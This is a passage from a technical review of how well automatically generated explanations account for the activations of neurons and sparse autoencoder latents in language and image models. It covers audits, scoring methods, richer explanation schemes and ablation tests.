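Atkinson and Feucht report that their final directions averaged 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the original neurons. That score corresponds to about 52% of the variance. The search moves each direction towards something describable, so the result isn't evidence that the network uses these directions. But it suggests that a short phrase can account for half of the variance in such a sample when the unit is easy to describe.

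Scores also fell steeply as the network being explained got larger. OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain. GPT-2 XL has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the same procedure may give even lower scores on a larger model.

### An audit of the best explanations

Huang and colleagues looked only at the successes. They counted about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total, and drew 300 of them at random. For each neuron they built two sets of test sentences:

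- To find inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence.
- To find inputs that activate the neuron but don't fit, they searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each sequence fit the explanation.

Any activation above zero counted as active. A manual check found that over 95% of the sentences were valid, and faulty and ambiguous ones were removed.

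The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. So the neurons were inactive on about a third of the phrases that fit their explanations, and about half of the sequences that activated them didn't fit the explanations. One neuron with the explanation "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" was active on "themselves" but not on "herself". Another, whose explanation was four-digit years, was active on "1959" but not on "2003". The explanations were still far better than chance, since explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00.

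These neurons all had high scores because the original test includes so little text that could show an explanation is wrong. Its five random excerpts will almost never contain a rare counterexample, such as "2001" for the earlier neuron that is active only on "2000". The audit would reveal that error, because half of its sentences for the explanation "year 2000 and 2001" would contain "2001". EleutherAI expects the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow, because their latents become sparser and more specific.

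The audit has the opposite bias, because it gives rare phrases as much weight as common ones. Suppose an explanation covers 20 phrases, and the neuron is active on the 12 most common, which make up 95% of the occurrences of all 20 in ordinary text. The audit would put the precision at 0.60, but on ordinary text it would be 0.95. Recall counts a faint activation as much as a strong one, so the half of the active sequences that the explanations missed could account for much more or much less than half of the variance.

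Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original score. All 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and the correlation within such a narrow range can be close to zero even when the score predicts F1 well over its full range. The result is a good reason not to prefer an explanation scoring 0.95 to one scoring 0.85, but it doesn't show whether explanations scoring 0.8 are better than those scoring 0.1.

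Several neurons in a layer often have similar explanations, so Huang and colleagues also tested whether groups of these neurons do better than single neurons. They trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of the neurons' activations plus a constant) to predict whether an input fits the explanation.

| Neurons in the probe | F1, neurons chosen by explanation | F1, neurons chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
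| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

When the probe uses 16 neurons, choosing them by their explanations improves F1 by only 0.04. So most of the rise down the middle column probably comes from the probe, which can find traces of a concept in almost any group of 16 neurons.

Some of the mismatch comes from vague wording. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", and many are worded like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not predict activity on question marks. A reader who counts question marks will probably measure higher recall and lower precision than one who doesn't. Because the researchers left out ambiguous sentences, vague wording can't account for all of the errors they found.

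### Do the explanations pick out neurons that the network uses?

A neuron could fit its explanation perfectly and still play no part in what the network does with the concept. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions, which work as follows:

1. Choose a task that the network always gets right and that depends on the concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is".
2. Run the network on a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
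3. Run the first prompt again with that activation in place of the neuron's own.
4. Check whether the network now answers "2001". If it still answers "2024", the neuron did not carry the year in a way that affected the answer.

The score is the percentage of prompt pairs in which the answer changes as predicted. The researchers chose a few concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. Their tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. In each case, they ranked the neurons by how well they scored on explanations for the concept, then replaced the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons and with neurons chosen for having high activations on the concept's tokens and low activations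 on others.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as random ones. Those chosen by explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen by their activations. The explanations were bad at finding the influential neurons. Replacing all the neurons had a large effect, especially in the first layer, where the 20% whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect.

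The comparison is somewhat unfair to the explanations, because the activation-based ranking used the test inputs while the explanations came from general text. Even so, using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer. The useful groups contained hundreds of neurons, which suggests that a single neuron is too small a unit for this test, however good its explanation.

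### High scores that explain nothing within a passage

Another 2023 project, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, compared neurons with directions learned by sparse autoencoders. The learned directions had higher simulation scores in layers of neurons but not in the residual stream, at least on the usual mix of top and random excerpts. But when the project scored the two kinds of excerpt separately, the learned directions did better than every alternative on both.

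The reversal is possible because a correlation over mixed excerpts also rewards telling the two kinds apart. Suppose a direction has an average activation of 8 in the top excerpts, with a standard deviation of 2 from token to token, and an activation of 0 in the random ones. An explanation that identifies only the subject of the top excerpts leads the simulator to predict the same high number for every token in them. If the two kinds of excerpt contribute equally many tokens, the variance between them is 16 and the average variance within them is 2, so the correlation is

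$$\sqrt{\frac{16}{16+2}} \approx 0.94$$

even though the explanation accounts for none of the variation within any excerpt. A sparser direction, active on only a few tokens in each top excerpt, doesn't get this advantage. Its explanation could have a correlation of 0.6 within both kinds of excerpt and still get a lower combined score.

The project's explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" got its high score in this way. A high correlation can therefore mean either that an explanation predicts which tokens activate the unit or only that it predicts which documents do.

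### Better explainers for a larger model

Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce tried to improve the explainer in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They described all 458,752 neurons in the multilayer perceptrons (the blocks that contain a transformer's neurons) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters. These neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, so each one got two descriptions, one for each sign.

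The main improvement was to generate many candidate descriptions and keep the best. For each neuron, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates from different selections of top-activating excerpts. A second fine-tuned model acted as the simulator and scored each candidate on other text. For one neuron, five of the candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The lowest-scoring was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", and the highest-scoring was a list of word fragments that included "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A researcher who asked for only one description could easily have concluded that this neuron had no simple explanation.

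The selected descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. A score of 0.61 leaves about 63% of the variance in the test sample unexplained, and a score of 0.55 leaves about 70%. A more capable explainer that read the same excerpts and wrote the same kind of short phrase seems unlikely to account for most of the unexplained variance. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also found that explanations of latents by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human were of similar quality.

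The lead of machine-written descriptions over human-written ones may be smaller than it looks. Choi and colleagues trained their final simulator on the best machine-written descriptions, so it may interpret that style better than it interprets human writing. The test also used the 20 held-out excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. The researchers say that model behaviour sometimes depends on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover. They hope to include these in future.

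The score of 0.61 is about four times the 0.147 reported a year earlier for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. Some of the difference must come from better explanations, because choosing the best of 25 raises scores a lot. But the two studies also used different models, simulators and proportions of top excerpts, and neither provides the figures needed to separate these effects.

### Neurons compared with latents

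Paulo and colleagues made the most direct comparison between neurons and sparse autoencoder latents. They tested more than 500 latents, using 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts for each. The activating texts were drawn ten from each tenth of the range of activation strength. They scored the explanations with detection, fuzzing and a test that takes less compute, which measures the similarity between numerical representations of the explanation and the text.

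Explanations of latents scored significantly higher than explanations of neurons, and explanations of latents from larger dictionaries scored higher than those from smaller ones. One possible reason is that latents are inactive most of the time, which makes it easier to say when they are active. The researchers tested this by making the neurons sparser, counting only the few most active ones on each token. This raised the neurons' scores, but they remained significantly below those of the latents. Sparsity therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest is presumably because latents respond to sets of inputs that are easier to describe.

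Latents can still be hard to explain. The paper includes a few chosen at random from those active on an ordinary sentence. Guessing would score about 0.5 on detection and fuzzing. One latent, with the explanation "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, whose long explanation begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68 and 0.56.

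The choice of examples for the explainer also mattered. Explanations based on the top-activating texts were concise and better at ruling out texts on which the latent was inactive. But they often failed on weaker activity, and their accuracy fell most in the lowest tenths of the range. Explanations based on texts from across the whole range did better there, though some were too broad to be informative. Testing only on top-activating texts would not have shown this difference.

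Very rare latents are a gap in this evidence. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 15% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B were never active, so nobody could test explanations of them on that text. About another 15% were active no more than 200 times. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents for the same model, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times.

These tests check only whether a latent is active. They therefore support the claim that short explanations predict when latents are active better than they predict when neurons are, but they don't measure the share of variance that explanations miss in either.

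### Tests over the whole range of activations

The final version of *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen et al., 2026) estimates correlations over a whole dataset, though for image models. The researchers took 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Five methods each explained all 200 neurons, giving 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. For each pair, three crowdworkers judged whether the explanation fit each of 180 images. The researchers sampled informative images more often and then reweighted them to correct for this, so the results estimate the correlation over the full set of 50,000 images.

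The crowdworkers' labels were noisy, with an error rate of about 23%, compared with 13% in the earlier version of the study. To reduce the noise, the researchers combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely each image was to fit. In one version the prior was the same for every image. In the other it came from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Average correlations, as Oikarinen and colleagues report them, were:

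| Explanation method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| INVERT (one concept) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

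Even the best average, 0.25, corresponds to only about 6% of the variance for a neuron with exactly that score. The average share depends on how much the scores vary:

$$\text{average of } \rho^2 = (\text{average of } \rho)^2 + \text{variance of } \rho \text{ across neurons}$$

For ViT-B-16, the standard error of the best average is 0.021. With 100 neurons, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the average of $\rho^2$ is about $0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10$. The same calculation gives 0.04 for ResNet-50. The unexplained share is therefore around 90% for ViT-B-16 and 96% for ResNet-50. These estimates are rough. Estimation error adds to the spread and so raises the average of $\rho^2$, while wrong labels generally lower it.

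Wrong labels are probably not the main reason for the low scores. In a separate test, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP instead of crowdworkers to label the images, and scored every neuron in both layers. Linear Explanations, again with one concept per neuron, had an average correlation of 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for ViT-B-16. These correlations are also low, although SigLIP makes mistakes too.

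Explanations of some neurons did much better than average. Several neurons in ViT-B-16 had correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to be active only on ibexes and mountain goats. Oikarinen and colleagues found no very high correlations in ResNet-50, where neurons are active on more inputs and are more often polysemantic. One ResNet-50 neuron, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates.

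Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which use large language models, did no better than simpler methods. The researchers attribute this to the two methods' focus on highly activating images, which makes their explanations too specific, and to the uneven quality of those explanations.

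The size of the lead is less certain. This version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its explanations, and the highest scores in the table also use SigLIP to interpret the ratings, so the same SigLIP errors may affect both. With the uniform prior, which avoids this overlap, the lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant for either model. All five methods leave most of the variance unexplained whichever prior is used.

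### Which results are comparable?

| Study | Unit | Metric | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL | Correlation | Top and random excerpts | 0.147 average |
| Bills and colleagues | Directions adjusted to fit explanations, layer 10 | Correlation | Top and random excerpts | 0.718 average |
| Huang and colleagues | 300 GPT-2 XL neurons scoring at least 0.8 | Precision, recall, F1 | Generated sentences and corpus text that activates the neuron | 0.64, 0.50, 0.56 |
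| *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* | Learned directions in the residual stream | Correlation | Top and random excerpts, together and apart | Better than alternatives only when scored apart |
| Choi and colleagues | Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correlation | 20 top and 5 random excerpts | 0.61 average |
| Paulo and colleagues | Latents and neurons | Detection, fuzzing, embedding similarity | Texts from all activation levels and inactive texts | Latents higher than neurons |
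| Oikarinen and colleagues | 200 neurons in two image classifiers | Correlation | Images weighted to represent the full dataset | 0.18 and 0.25 for the best method |

The two averages from Bills and colleagues can be compared because they share a network, a layer and a scoring method. The F1 of 0.56 from Huang and colleagues can't be compared with any of the correlations, and it describes only the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons. The detection and fuzzing scores help rank latents against neurons within the study that reports them, but they can't be converted into shares of variance.

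The correlations of 0.61 for Llama and 0.25 for ViT-B-16 don't show that neurons in language models are easier to explain than neurons in image models, because four fifths of the Llama excerpts were top-activating, while the image scores estimate the correlation over a whole dataset. For the invented weekday neuron, a similar change in sampling moved the squared correlation of a single explanation from 0.59 to 0.98. Scores also depend on the simulator, and Paulo and colleagues got higher simulation scores on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with Llama 70B.

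## What does the unexplained part consist of, and can richer explanations recover it?

The unexplained part contains several kinds of activity, and a method that recovers one kind may not recover another. Some neurons respond weakly to a second concept, some respond to one concept with varying strength, and some respond differently depending on context. Other activity follows no pattern that anyone has described.

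### Four kinds of missed activity

Neuron 136 in layer 4 of the image classifier ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. Oikarinen and Weng found this in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* by dividing the neuron's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into eight equal bands and plotting the image classes in each. An explanation based only on the images that activate the neuron most covers the snow but leaves the activity on dogs unexplained.

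Neuron 140 in the same layer responds mostly to birds, but to different kinds of bird at different activation levels. "Birds" would be a correct explanation, but it predicts the same activation for all of them. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) describes a similar neuron in ResNet-18, a smaller classifier. That neuron, number 455, responds to streets, and the contexts they appear in get more specific as its activation rises.

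Whether a neuron activates on an input that fits its explanation can also depend on context. The "days of the week" neuron in GPT-2 XL may be an example. It was active on one weekday name and not on another, though it may instead respond differently to the two days regardless of context.

Some activity has no good description. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had interpretability researchers inspect latents from a sparse autoencoder. One researcher found no common concept in the texts that activated latent 582. The researcher then tried "careful examination of records", a description from explanations written by language models, but several of the texts didn't match it.

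The boundaries between these kinds depend partly on what people know. If a bird neuron has an activation of 6 on one picture and 2 on another, something in the pictures explains why the activations differ. That difference looks like graded strength until someone notices that the pictures show different species, or the same species against different backgrounds.

### Top examples change with the dataset

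A pattern can also stay hidden because the dataset contains few examples of it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied this problem in an older language model by examining the sentences that most activated a neuron in several datasets. For neuron 221, the top sentences suggested one pattern in Quora questions, another in Wikipedia and a third in a collection of books. They found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron.

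Someone who used only one of these datasets could write a convincing explanation, and new sentences from the same dataset would rarely contradict it.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* traces the effect partly to the geometry of the space in which BERT represents sentences, and partly to datasets that each cover only a narrow slice of possible English. The same illusion occurs with weighted sums of neurons, so explaining directions instead of single neurons doesn't remove the problem by itself. Anyone explaining sparse autoencoder latents should also check them on more than one kind of text.

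### A separate formula for each range of activation

An earlier method called Compositional Explanations describes a neuron in an image model with a logical formula, such as "street AND NOT building". It uses images in which people have outlined and labelled the objects, and searches for the formula whose matching regions best overlap those where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU) and treats all lower activations as inactive.

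La Rosa and colleagues extended this to the rest of the range. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect all the neuron's nonzero activations and divide them into five ranges with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar values.
2. For each range, search for the formula of three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that best overlaps the regions where the activation is in that range.
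3. To save time, estimate the highest IoU that each formula could have from the sizes and outer edges of the labelled regions, and compute the real IoU only for the promising ones.

The shortcut in step 3 cut the number of formulas that needed a full check from about 40,000 to 129 per neuron on average. Search time for a single range fell from about an hour to less than two minutes, so explaining all five ranges now takes less time than explaining one used to.

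The average IoU rose from 0.08 with the original method to 0.15. This looks like a large gain, but most of it comes from the two lowest ranges:

| Range of activation | Average IoU | Neurons with a "default" formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% |
| Third | 0.12 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0% |

In the lowest range, the formulas are mostly lists of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across neurons. La Rosa and colleagues found that the method also produces them for untrained networks, whose neurons haven't learned any concepts. They call the activations these formulas describe unspecialized. A list of common colours covers a large part of almost any image, so it overlaps well with weak activity that occurs almost everywhere. Over the three upper ranges, where these default formulas are rare, the average IoU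 is about 0.10, only slightly above the original 0.08.

The formulas for the upper ranges still describe activity that the original method misses. Neuron 368 in ResNet-18, for example, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% of them to be polysemantic over the full range, whereas an earlier study by Mu and Andreas found 31% when considering only the highest activations. The researchers note that these judgments are subjective, and a neuron with up to 15 concepts in its formulas has more chances to include an unrelated one than a neuron with three. But the difference is large enough to suggest that many neurons look simple only at the top of their range.

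The formulas are also awkward to use for prediction. Each one describes the images in a given activation range, but someone predicting a neuron's activation doesn't know the range in advance. Only 18% of the area that fits the formula for the highest range has an activation that high. An image may also fit the formulas for several ranges, and the method has no rule for choosing between them. Oikarinen and Weng add that 15 concepts with complicated interactions are hard for a person to understand.

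### Weighted sums of concepts

Linear Explanations, the method that Oikarinen and Weng propose, predicts the activation directly. An explanation is a weighted sum of concepts, and its predicted activation for an image $x$ is

$$s(x) = w_1 P(\text{concept}_1 \mid x) + w_2 P(\text{concept}_2 \mid x) + \dots$$

where each $P$ is the probability that the concept is present in the image. The explanation of neuron 136 begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". A concept that activates the neuron less strongly gets a smaller weight, so a second concept at lower activation is no obstacle.

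To find the concepts and weights, the method goes through these steps:

1. Build a table $P$ of the probability that each concept is present in each image, using either the dataset's own labels or SigLIP, the image-and-text model mentioned earlier.
2. On 70% of the images, choose weights $w$ that make $\lVert w^\top P - q \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(w)$ small. Here $q$ lists the neuron's activations and $R$ is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
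3. Take the ten concepts with the largest weights, and try adding each to the explanation. Keep the one that most improves the correlation on another 10% of the images.
4. Repeat step 3 until no concept adds more than 0.02 to the correlation, or until the explanation has ten concepts.

The final score is the correlation on the remaining 20% of the images. These are ordinary images, so strongly activating examples don't inflate the scores. The table compares the SigLIP version of the method with CLIP-Dissect, which gives each neuron a single phrase.

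| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations | Average number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 4.68 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 4.25 |
| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 6.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.82 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

For a ResNet-50 neuron with the average score, the share of variance explained rises from about 3.5% to 14%. The extra concepts probably account for much of this increase, because the one-concept version tested later explained only about 6%. The extra concepts helped less for ViT-B/16, where the one-concept version already had an average score of 0.30. These comparisons are approximate because the two studies may differ in other ways.

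Each further concept also adds less. The average correlation was 0.355 when every ResNet-50 neuron was given exactly four concepts and 0.377 with five, so the fifth concept raised the variance explained by less than two percentage points. To predict the activation by hand, a reader has to judge how likely each of the five concepts is, multiply by the weights and add up the results, which is much more work than checking whether a picture shows a bird.

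A short explanation doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron is simple. Explanations of ViT neurons used fewer than two concepts on average, and Oikarinen and Weng think this is because these neurons tend to be either easy to describe or nearly impossible to describe. A few had correlations above 0.9 and needed only one concept. For the neurons with the worst explanations, the search stopped early because no concept helped.

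Some of the advantage over CLIP-Dissect comes from using a second SigLIP model as the simulator. When the researchers replaced it with CLIP, an older model of a similar kind, the ResNet-50 score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 and the score for CLIP-Dissect fell from 0.19 to 0.17, so the lead shrank by about a third.

Weighted sums have trouble with context. Suppose a neuron is active only when two concepts occur together, such as a weekday in a sentence about history. If the two concepts occur independently, each in a fraction $p$ of inputs, the best weighted sum explains only

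$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

of the variance. For concepts that each occur in 10% of inputs, this is 18%, although the formula "weekday AND history" would explain everything. Adding the combination itself to the list of candidate concepts would solve the problem, but 1,000 concepts have almost half a million pairs, and most of them would be too rare to fit reliably.

### A range for each concept

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, link each concept to a range of a neuron's activation. Their method, NeuronLens, starts from texts with known labels, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. It records a neuron's activation on all the stories with a given label and computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The range for that concept is

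$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \mu + \tau\sigma]$$

where the researcher chooses $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ includes more of the concept's activations and also more of everyone else's.

Neuron 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B shows why the middle of the activation range matters. Among science and technology stories, those near the neuron's average activation were about computer chips. Those with higher activations mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and some with lower activations also involved sport. An explainer that saw only the strongest examples would probably overemphasize business.

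Within each label, a neuron's activations form an approximately bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Haider and colleagues measured the largest gap between each neuron's cumulative distribution and a perfect Gaussian's. The gap was under 10 percentage points for more than 99% of Llama's neurons on four of five datasets, and for 91% on the fifth.

This regularity describes the residual but doesn't reduce it. For a story about technology, the best prediction from the label alone is still $\mu$, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error. NeuronLens therefore measures how much activation varies within a concept, but doesn't predict which technology stories fall above or below the average.

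The ranges can overlap heavily even when the labels are informative. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) use $\tau = 2.5$ when they test this method in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. Suppose two equally common concepts have Gaussian activations with the same $\sigma$, and their means are $2\sigma$ apart. The labels then explain half of the variance, but 69% of the activations for either concept fall inside the other's range. The ranges stop overlapping only when the means are $5\sigma$ apart, and by then the labels explain 86% of the variance.

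Haider and colleagues measured the benefit by trying to remove one concept from a model while keeping the others. Suppressing only the activations in the concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than suppressing the whole neuron, and up to 14 points less in Llama. Ranges are therefore useful for editing a network, but this experiment didn't measure how well they predict activations. NeuronLens also requires labelled examples of every concept, so it can't find concepts that nobody has labelled.

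### A separate description for each meaning

For text neurons without labelled data, *NeuronScope* has language models write several descriptions. One model lists everything the neuron's strongest examples seem to have in common. Another breaks the list into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups the ones with similar meanings. The method then scores a description from each group against the neuron's activations and prompts for a better one, usually for about five rounds.

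The method found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only two to three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the descriptions raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 5 of Llama it rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and in layer 5 of Gemma from 0.60 to 0.66.

These gains come from the final rewriting step alone, because the baseline splits the neuron into the same groups but skips that step. They don't show how much a neuron's residual shrinks when it has five descriptions instead of one. The method's formal definition also scores each description only on its own group of strongly activating text, so a set of descriptions could score well and still miss most of the neuron's weaker activity.

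The main drawback of richer explanations is the extra computing time, since every neuron needs several models and repeated scoring. They also take more effort to read. Five separate descriptions are easier to read than a formula with 15 concepts, but unless each description comes with a predicted activation, readers can learn only when the neuron is active, not how strongly.

### Do sparse autoencoders separate the concepts?

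Researchers can choose units that need shorter explanations instead of writing longer ones. Fereidouni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder latents separate concepts better than the original network's neurons. They argue that counting the concepts that activate a unit, or comparing average activations, is too crude, because a unit can respond to two concepts at clearly different levels.

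Their measure uses the whole distribution of activations for each concept. Let $f_i$ be a unit's distribution on concept $i$, let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The separability of the unit is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

which is 0 when all the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. If the concepts are equally common, $D^2$ is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that the activation removes.

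On news stories on four topics, the average separability in Gemma-2-2B was 0.37 for neurons, 0.65 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 0.71 for one of about 65,000. For units with exactly those scores, the activation removes 13%, 42% and 50% of the uncertainty about the topic, respectively. Latents scored higher than neurons on all five datasets, but the gain was much smaller for texts labelled by emotion, where the averages were 0.32, 0.43 and 0.45.

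Rare latents may have raised these averages. A unit automatically gets a separability of 1 if all its activations come from one concept, so a latent that is active on only one story in the dataset scores 1 whatever it responds to. This may especially have inflated the improvement from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, since larger dictionaries tend to have more rare latents.

Even in the dictionaries, many latents respond to several concepts. In a dataset of words labelled by part of speech, the researchers took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four labels. About 38% of these units were shared by all four labels in the original network, compared with about 18% in the smaller dictionary.

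The experiments on removing concepts also suggest that latents still need ranges. Weakening each activation according to the probability that it came from the unwanted concept was more precise with latents than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Suppressing whole units was better with latents in only 19 of 40. Separability doesn't measure an explanation's residual, though. A latent could respond only to sports stories, with a separability of 1, while its activation varied greatly from one sports story to the next.

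### Is the explainer or the unit at fault?

Oikarinen and Weng suggest their low scores could come from the explanations, the simulator or the neurons, and they believe much of the difficulty lies in the neurons.

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help people judge whether a failure comes from the explainer or the latent. They applied it to 16,384 latents from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. For each latent, the system shows 20 activating texts from across the range of activation strength, explanations from three language models, and three scores for each explanation. Three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours sorting latents. A classifier then learned from each researcher's choices and sorted the rest.

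| Category | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Explanations missed a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Explanations missed a pattern in the context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| No coherent pattern in the activating texts | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Concept split arbitrarily between two latents | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Taken at face value, 84% to 90% of the failures come from the latents and the rest from the explainers. But the researchers labelled only about 100 latents each, and the classifiers' labels were poor. Kim and colleagues scored the labels against a reference set of 233 latents, made with the help of a language model, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. The researchers' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' scored 0.23 to 0.29.

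The researchers' own labels are better evidence. In total, the researchers found no coherent pattern in 61 cases, and in 20 they found one that the explanations had missed. Cases with no coherent pattern still outnumber those with a missed pattern by about three to one, but the system picked many of these latents because they were hard to classify, so the ratio may not hold for the whole dictionary.

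Even a careful reader can fail to see a pattern that is there. One researcher first rejected the explanation "missing" for latent 10361 because few of the texts seemed to fit. A closer look showed that many of them expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and the researcher changed the label to well explained. (Kim and colleagues count this as a possible case of anchoring, since the researcher had read the explanations before the texts.)

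Kim and colleagues also say that polysemantic latents may need their own category. A latent that responds to two unrelated topics can look incoherent to someone searching for one pattern in 20 texts. Some latents in the "no coherent pattern" row may therefore have two or three good descriptions, which an explainer that writes only one description will miss.

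## Does the unexplained part affect the network's output?

A large residual would matter less if the rest of the network didn't use it. A neuron might respond weakly to months only because nothing in training prevented it, while later layers use only its activity on weekdays. Correlation and variance explained can't show which activity later layers use. Researchers can check this with ablation, in which they replace the neuron's activation with another value, run the rest of the network as usual and measure how much the output changes. The result depends heavily on the choice of replacement value.

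### Four replacements for an activation

Setting the activation to zero tests whether the network depends on the neuron at all, because it removes everything, including any constant level that later layers rely on. Replacing the activation with the neuron's overall mean keeps that level but removes the variation, so it tests whether differences in activation between inputs affect the output.

The third replacement is the simulated value, which ideally keeps the explained part and deletes the residual. The fourth is the neuron's real activation on another token, chosen at random from the tokens with the same verdict. This also keeps the explained part but scrambles the residual instead of deleting it. If the output hardly changes, the network doesn't depend on what the explanation leaves out.

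The table applies all four to the invented weekday neuron and its explanation "days of the week".

| Replacement | Strong weekday (really 6) | Month (really 3) | Mean squared change over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Overall mean | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Simulated value | 5 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Real activation from the same group | 6 or 2 | 0, rarely 3 | 0.64 |

The neuron's activation on a weekday is always 6 or 2, so the simulated value of 5 never occurs in the real network. Later layers might react oddly to it. The fourth replacement avoids this problem because it only uses values that the neuron has on weekdays.

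The fourth replacement is the idea behind *Causal Scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research for testing claims about how a network computes something. Suppose someone claims that an activation represents whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. The lists 5, 6, 7 and 8, 0, 4 both start with such a number, so if the claim is right, the network should perform equally well on the first list when it receives the activation from the second. The full method works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps as the claim permits. It also replaces activations that are unimportant under the claim with activations from random inputs. It then compares the network's average loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, with and without the swaps.

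Redwood Research argues that zero and mean ablation test the wrong claim. People who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activations carry no relevant information, not that the network would work equally well with the component deleted. Replacing its activations with those from other inputs removes the information but keeps the usual range of values.

An explanation can pass this test without being right. Any explanation passes if the network doesn't use the neuron. An explanation also passes if it is so detailed that it puts every token in its own group, because each activation can then only be swapped for itself.

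The fourth replacement also needs its own baseline. If an explanation accounts for a share $V$ of the variance, the mean squared changes in activation are:

$$\text{mean: } \mathrm{Var}(a) \qquad \text{simulated value: } (1-V)\,\mathrm{Var}(a) \qquad \text{same-group swap: } 2(1-V)\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$$

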